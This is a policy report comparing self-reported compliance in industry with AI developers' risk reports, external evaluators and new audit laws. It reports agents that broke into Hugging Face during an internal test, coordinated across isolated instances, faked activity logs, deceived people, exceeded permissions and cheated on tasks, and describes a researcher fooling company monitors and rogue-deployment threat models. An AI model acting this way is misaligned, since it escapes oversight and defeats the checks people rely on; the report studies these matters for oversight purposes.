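The new system also did not get more plants to report. Each year, about three in ten plants filed no audit, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that did not file under the old system. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but consider these figures far from definitive.

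Audits of plants in Gujarat were unreliable when the plants paid their auditors, almost nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors risked losing customers if they reported bad results. The audits became much more reliable when researchers changed all three conditions.

### Banks' own estimates of risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers default. The international Basel rules require more capital for riskier loans. Since the 2000s, they have let banks estimate that risk with their own models, if a supervisor approves the models first. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains by reporting that its borrowers are safe. An AI developer is in a similar position when its own test results determine which safeguards it needs.

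German banks moved in stages to regulation based on their own risk models. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to study the effects, and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially the banks that gained most from doing so. In a working-paper version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. At that rate, if a bank expected 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, 15 to 20 would default.

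The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the new approach defaulted more often, even though banks held less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they set their prices, and that their forecasts were not just honest but too optimistic.

A regulator can sometimes detect this kind of bias without waiting for defaults. Several banks often lend jointly to one large borrower, and each makes its own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low figure, reported lower risk for the same borrowers. The effect was larger for big, risky and opaque loans. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the difference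 in estimated default probability across a bank's whole portfolio could be as large as one percentage point.

Plosser and Santos found that the weaker banks' estimates were also less informative; they explained less of the variation in loan interest rates. A regulator can't correct for the bias by scaling every estimate up by the same factor, because the size of the bias depends on how short of capital each bank is, and no correction can supply the information the estimates lack.

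Comparing banks' estimates would also miss the error if every bank in a syndicate used the same overoptimistic assumption, because the estimates would agree and all be too low.

Banking regulators have partly protected themselves by relying less on banks' reports. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes the leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital that a bank must hold no matter how safe its models rate its loans. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirements.

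The banks estimated their own risk, and a high estimate immediately increased the capital they had to hold. Defaults provided an independent measurement, but only after the banks had benefited from reporting low risk.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese local governments used to report their own progress towards air pollution targets set by the central government, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Like companies that report on themselves, they had a reason to report good news. The central government then introduced automatic monitoring, on different dates in different cities.

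*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each new monitor started working. Air quality is unlikely to change suddenly on that day, so a jump in the figures probably comes from the reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

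A new instrument might simply give higher readings than the old one, so the jump alone doesn't prove that officials had manipulated the figures. But in the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities where the air was actually dirtier. A change of instruments would not obviously explain the link with income.

The link with dirtier air is a particular problem for regulators. If reports are least accurate where conditions are worst, a regulator who judges them by their average error will overestimate their reliability in the cases that matter most.

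The false figures probably affected residents as well. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little.

Before monitoring was automated, the officials who had to meet the targets also controlled the evidence of whether they had met them, and honestly reporting a bad figure counted against them. Automatic monitoring gave the central government a measurement that did not depend on those officials' willingness to report it.

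### Two aircraft with approved paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that should have identified the danger. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case missed the key dangers. The people who worked on it widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports properly.

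Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. A writer who has to describe the risks may look harder for them than one who has to show that an aircraft is safe.

The independent check was a formality, because the ministry had paid for a completed document and a thorough search for faults would have meant more work and delay for everyone.

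The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had more technical expertise when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, but it also relied heavily on the manufacturer. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS took readings from only one of two sensors on the outside of the aircraft. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

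The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By 2016, it had delegated 87% of this work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the agency also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes to the aircraft, and that Boeing did not list MCAS as one.

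The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose audit Gates describes, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees doing the FAA's work were independent enough. Yet Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process.

The House committee's Democratic staff argued that if an aircraft can comply with the rules and still crash twice, the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. But one case can't show how often delegation fails. The inspector general noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and the agency's head told Congress that the certification system was "not broken", according to Good Morning America.

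The Boeing case shows how a competent regulator can miss a dangerous feature, because it is less likely to examine a change closely if the company describes it as minor. House investigators concluded that Boeing had played down MCAS to avoid greater scrutiny and additional pilot training.

Even a regulator's own tests may not be independent of the company. After the crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

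Boeing employed the people who did most of the checking, and describing MCAS more candidly would have taken the company more time and money. The FAA did not have a good enough assessment of its own to reveal what Boeing had left out.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The day before the first crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain later recorded the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had used the switches, so the next crew lacked information that could have helped them.

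American aviation has had a system for sharing safety information since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

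Several rules reduce the risk of reporting honestly. NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection covers only unintentional violations, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

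A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that air traffic control may have recorded it. Reporting the mistake takes a few minutes and could save the pilot's licence, while staying silent offers no protection. The reporting programme therefore appeals to pilots partly because there is often independent evidence of their mistakes.

Nobody has tested NASA's aviation safety reporting programme the way Duflo and colleagues tested Gujarat's audits. Flying has become much safer since the programme began in 1976, but for many reasons. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often an event happens. The programme has succeeded in collecting descriptions of hazards.

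Pilots report without payment, to an agency that can't punish them, and a report about an honest mistake costs them almost nothing.

### Where AI is different

The table compares these cases with the risk summaries that California receives about developers' internal use of their models.

| Case | Who controlled or paid for the report | Independent measurement | Cost of reporting bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
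| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Almost none | Auditor could lose customers |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers assigned the auditor and paid from a central fund | Repeat readings, usually within weeks | None for the auditor |
| Bank models | The bank | Later defaults and other lenders' estimates | More capital |
| Chinese cities before automation | Local government | Little until automation | Missed targets |
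| Nimrod | The ministry paid the manufacturer | Adviser who did not read the reports properly | More work and delay |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Inadequate for MCAS | More scrutiny and pilot training |
| Pilots' reports | The pilot | Often radar or flight records | Very little |
| California's internal-use summaries | The developer | None routinely | Possible scrutiny and restrictions |

California's summaries look more like the failures than the successes. But not all lessons from the other industries carry over to AI, mainly because people in most of those industries could eventually check whether a report was accurate. An engineer could test the same chimney ten days later, and a lender could see whether a borrower repaid the loan.

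Suppose a bank predicts that 1% of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 18 do. If the prediction was right and defaults were independent, 18 or more defaults would happen only about 1.4% of the time. The regulator would have good reason to distrust the bank's model after a single year.

Suppose that ten AI developers each report a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true figure for each is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them will cause one in the next ten years. Their reports would look accurate, even though they had understated the risk tenfold. A catastrophe could expose the error, but only after the harm was done.

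A regulator could still check parts of a developer's report. Inspectors could recheck a random 20% of figures such as test scores or the share of code changes that an expert reviewed, much as they could recheck pollution readings from a chimney. This would show whether the developer had reported its measurements truthfully, but not whether a low score meant a low risk of catastrophe.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Gujarat's plants similarly knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. Unannounced visits dealt with this problem. That fix is harder to apply to models, because the test questions themselves may reveal the test.

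AI also has far fewer companies to study. Duflo and colleagues could measure the average effect of a reform because they had 473 plants and more than 30 audit firms. Nobody could run a comparable experiment on a handful of frontier developers. Gujarat's regulator had fixed legal limits, whereas AI developers set their own capability thresholds. Banks can check their models against years of similar loans, but AI developers may replace a model within months.

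The small number of companies would also make a confidential near-miss programme harder to run. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but doing the same would do little to hide which of five AI developers filed a report.

AI models are easier to check than factories in one respect, because two teams can ask identical copies of a model the same questions, while a factory's past emissions can't be measured again. A regulator could borrow the method that Plosser and Santos used on loan syndicates and have several evaluators estimate the same model's abilities, including some whom the developer had not chosen or paid. If the developer's own evaluators repeatedly gave lower estimates, the regulator could detect a bias before anyone was harmed. The regulator would still miss any mistake that all the evaluators shared.

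Accurate reports may also change behaviour less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants there cleaned up when their regulator, which was known for cutting off polluters' electricity, started to receive honest readings. California can't order a developer to shut down a model, so an accurate report to the state gives a developer less reason to make its model safer.

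## Evaluators with inside access

In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's reading by testing the same chimney a few days later. The nearest equivalent in AI is an independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its claims. METR, the nonprofit that struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, has done much of this work. An evaluator can contradict a developer only about what the developer lets it see, so the kind of access it has matters.

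### What each level of access can contradict

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator reads the full report, including passages that the public can't see. METR did this in early 2026 for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had redacted five passages. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. This access lets an evaluator dispute a developer's claim that its redactions don't matter, but isn't enough to tell whether the figures in the report are right.

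Questions to staff can bring out facts that the report omits. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen. It learned that an automated scan of the model's training tasks, which looked for tasks that reward power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks, which settled most of METR's concern. METR also learned that a test of the model's skill at secretly completing side tasks had methodological problems. The model had probably scored too high, which was mildly reassuring about the model, but METR became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

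For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a similar list of questions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But such answers include only what staff know and choose to mention.

An evaluator who can run the model doesn't have to rely on the developer's scores. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's test, but in pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The two tests differed, so neither result refutes the other. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's result would have known little about how Astra behaves when its instructions are vague. AISI's figure is an outside signal in that OpenAI didn't produce it, although AISI needed OpenAI to supply the model.

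Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but the point about timing is correct, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

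Evaluators can find evidence in internal logs that contradicts a developer's account of an incident. After the breach, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher examined OpenAI's records. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored, whereas early press accounts said they were looking for the answers.

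Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site, then extended this to six. To read all 70,000 messages in that time, each investigator would have needed to read nearly 3,900 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, according to the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents under investigation had also faked parts of their activity logs, so even a careful reading of the logs could have misled the investigators.

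Evaluators who work on site can find out whether a safeguard works. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought the same attack would be very hard for models at the time.

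METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new weaknesses in its internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An exercise like this could have distinguished Company A from Company B in the earlier example, where both gave identical lists of safeguards.

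| Access | Example of a claim it can contradict | What the evaluator can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the report | "The redactions do not affect our conclusion" | Wrong or selective figures |
| Answers from staff | "The scan covered all our training tasks" | Facts that staff don't know or don't mention |
| The model | "The model does not attack outside targets" | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
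| Internal logs | "Only a few agents took part" | Events that nobody logged, or that a model covered up |
| Work on site | "Our monitoring would catch this" | Anything there was no time to examine |

### Four companies in one report

METR has also assessed several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR assessed each company's situation over one month, without waiting for a model release. The assessment therefore covered the internal use that California's regulator learns about only through confidential summaries.

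METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They had no right to approve the text, though some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

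The central question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

When METR assessed the agents' means, it found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used the models.

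The evidence on motive included incidents that the companies had reported to METR privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or seem to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and METR's researcher had disabled or fooled the monitors at Anthropic. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat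 the exercise in late 2026.

A company would have had little reason to write the first half of that conclusion about itself. METR's report is therefore more credible than four separate statements of low risk. It is less useful for deciding which company to investigate, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. An official who wanted to know whether Google's monitoring was better than Meta's would need the private reports.

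METR also acknowledges that any company could have left the project silently, for any reason, before approving the disclosure of its information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. In its redaction statement, METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. But METR made that judgement itself, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details that it did not flag.

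### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). Its later reviews are more detailed and assess each claim's evidence, reasoning and conclusion separately.

In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage might happen and argued that each contributed little risk. METR agreed about five and mostly agreed about the other three.

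METR was less convinced by the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and marked its view as "uncertain". The model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios in those tests. It had also cheated in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though differences in METR's methods make the comparison rough. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's assessment had missed behaviour like this, it might have missed something worse.

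Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, although misalignment could also arise in earlier stages. METR's remaining advice included monitoring nearly all use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, up from 10%.

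METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February, on the risk that AI would automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

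The history of that sentence shows how much an evaluator can learn by asking questions. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that three of the 16 people first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Staff contacted those five, and Anthropic reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. Nobody asked the people who gave reassuring answers whether they had misunderstood it too. Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes an accurate version, in which one person did not answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

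Even the corrected result is weak evidence of a very low risk, because "below 50%" was the lowest answer on the form. All fifteen could have thought the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", surveying more people and using more neutral wording. It published a second version of its review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A regulator could therefore accept the conclusion on METR's authority, but the same reasoning wouldn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because there would be no record of public use.

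METR also published the review late, in May, about three months after the report it examined. By then, Anthropic had developed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered.

METR's sharpest disagreement came on 5 November, in two documents about the speed of AI research at Anthropic. It had spent about 11 weeks on internal data, interviewed staff, and read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

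METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research. The estimate may not apply to messier work that is harder to grade. But a regulator who had read only the public August report would have thought she had more time to prepare than METR believed she did.

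A regulator would have had trouble checking METR's reasoning. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that its report ran to about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have become "a roadmap for others to go faster".

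This is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but a much weaker one to giving them to a regulator in confidence.

### How often evaluators miss a flaw

The value of an evaluator's clean verdict depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a problem if one existed. Researchers can measure that likelihood with a blind exercise, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is.

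Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used during its training. The model learned, for example, that the scoring favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team failed to find it when it could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

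One failure in four suggests a miss rate of 25%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that evaluators never report a flaw in a sound model. A report of no serious flaw should lower her estimate to 5.9% if evaluators miss 25% of flaws, but only to 16.8% if they miss 81%.

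More exercises would narrow the range. If evaluators missed five of 20 planted flaws, the interval for their miss rate would run from about 9% to 49%, and a clean verdict would lower her estimate to between 2% and 11%. Twenty exercises would be expensive, but the results could help her interpret many later reports.

False alarms also matter. In the later sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, flags were of little use at first because the investigators had flagged every normal model too.

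Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a measured miss rate probably understates the real one. The same method could test reviewers of documents. With the regulator's agreement, a developer could put ten wrong figures into a copy of its report and count how many the reviewer caught. METR found the miscounted survey answer, which shows that it can catch a real mistake, but nobody knows how many it missed.

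### Whether evaluators can afford to disagree

Evaluators may also find a problem and hesitate to publish it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the pressure that Gujarat's auditors felt when the factories paid them. It does accept free access to models and free tokens (the units by which companies charge for model use), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Their value is probably small compared with METR's other income, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

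Access is harder to replace than money, because no donor can give METR access to OpenAI's unreleased models. METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Hatheway gave no example of such an incentive affecting CAISI, the federal testing centre, but METR has given a mild example from its own work.

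METR's record suggests that the effect is limited. It published the miscounted survey answer and the finding that Anthropic's August report understated the pace of research. Anthropic had a general right to veto the reviews of its February reports, but it vetoed neither and requested only one small change of wording to protect confidential information.

A veto misleads readers less if they can see that it was used. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 20 of which are damaging, and developers block 16 of the damaging ones. If readers don't know about the blocked reviews, they see 84, of which only four, or 4.8%, are damaging. If the evaluators announce every review when they start it, readers also see that 16 never appeared and can draw their own conclusions. Anthropic let METR announce that its reviews were under way, which made Anthropic's veto much less useful for hiding bad news.

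| Work | What the developer could do | Would readers know? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 reports | Veto publication | Probably, because METR could announce the review |
| Frontier Risk Report | Withdraw early, or redact its own information | Not about a withdrawal. About redactions only if METR thought them important |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Redact sensitive facts from a broad public summary | The evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own |
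| METR inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Require narrowly defined redactions | Yes, and METR can dispute them publicly |

Developers also choose their evaluators, and a company could pick one that asks easy questions. Random assignment, the remedy in Gujarat, needs a large pool of evaluators, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have few people to send. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He nevertheless called the arrangement a real step. Six people can test a few important claims thoroughly, but a regulator shouldn't assume they approve of everything they don't mention.

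*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for improving these arrangements. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence a reader can have in them. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, while at the highest level they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

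Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1. They recommend level 2, which adds more internal access and an assessment of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. By their standard, even a good audit today can't rule out serious deception by the developer.

They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors, and standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the writers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain influence from a larger auditing industry. But they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw firms' accreditation, including that of their own employers.

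Developers legitimately worry about giving evaluators this access. An evaluator who has seen one company's training methods might later work for a rival or have the information stolen. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

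### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside checks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, since it can't do the work without Anthropic's cooperation.

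Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic seems to have made a concession.

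METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and the others have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

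The November findings on research speed don't yet show how well the new arrangement works. McCandlish said that project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", which depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data and discussions with its engineers.

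| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
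| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. *Mother Jones*, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reaches the same conclusion more harshly. Both are right about the pledge, because an ordinary employee can usually talk to a colleague without the company choosing which one, and an evaluator looking for a hidden problem needs that freedom more.

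OpenAI can fairly reply that a team reviewing a set of tests doesn't need access to everything. The agreements also improve on OpenAI's summer exercise with METR and Redwood in at least one respect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its team of six may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denied the team access to an important log, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions did not cover that log, and the official in California would know what to ask for.

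The agreements are also short. Apollo's team will stay for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Both are much longer than the three days Apollo had to test Astra, but California law does not require OpenAI to invite either group back.

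## Legal powers and incentives that make candid reports more likely

METR and the other outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A legislature can give officials and auditors access without an invitation, and it can change what a developer gains by misleading them. Under the earlier formula, a developer benefits from candour only if the chance of detection is high enough, given the size of the fine and the gain from deception. A law can raise that chance, increase the penalty for being caught, or reduce what a developer loses by telling the truth. Lawmakers in 2026 concentrated on detection and did little to reduce that loss.

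### Powers to check a developer's answers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers don't show whether the developer has complied or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk. The developer must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

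The fines for incomplete answers matter because a vague report often contains no false statements. An EU official who read "appropriate safeguards, including human oversight" could ask whether an expert had reviewed every change to training code, and if not, how many. Company B would then have to give its figure of 1,550 out of 5,000, refuse, or lie.

The official still has to know what to ask. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests, so outsiders may never learn what the first binding requests covered or how the companies replied. Publishing at least the number and subjects of the requests would show other developers that someone might check their answers too.

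SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to test a model. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can issue subpoenas, and at the end of September he served one on OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents. He sued the company on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times.

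The state says OpenAI admitted during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery in the lawsuit, when each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. But the public may see little of that evidence if the two sides settle before trial.

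### Compulsory audits and registered auditors

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028. Each developer will publish a redacted summary, but the full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois officials should therefore be able to read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report on the speed of its research.

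The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Suppose half of all dangerous companies break their frameworks and the other half follow frameworks that demand too little. An auditor who caught 60% of the companies that broke their frameworks would expose only 30% of the dangerous companies.

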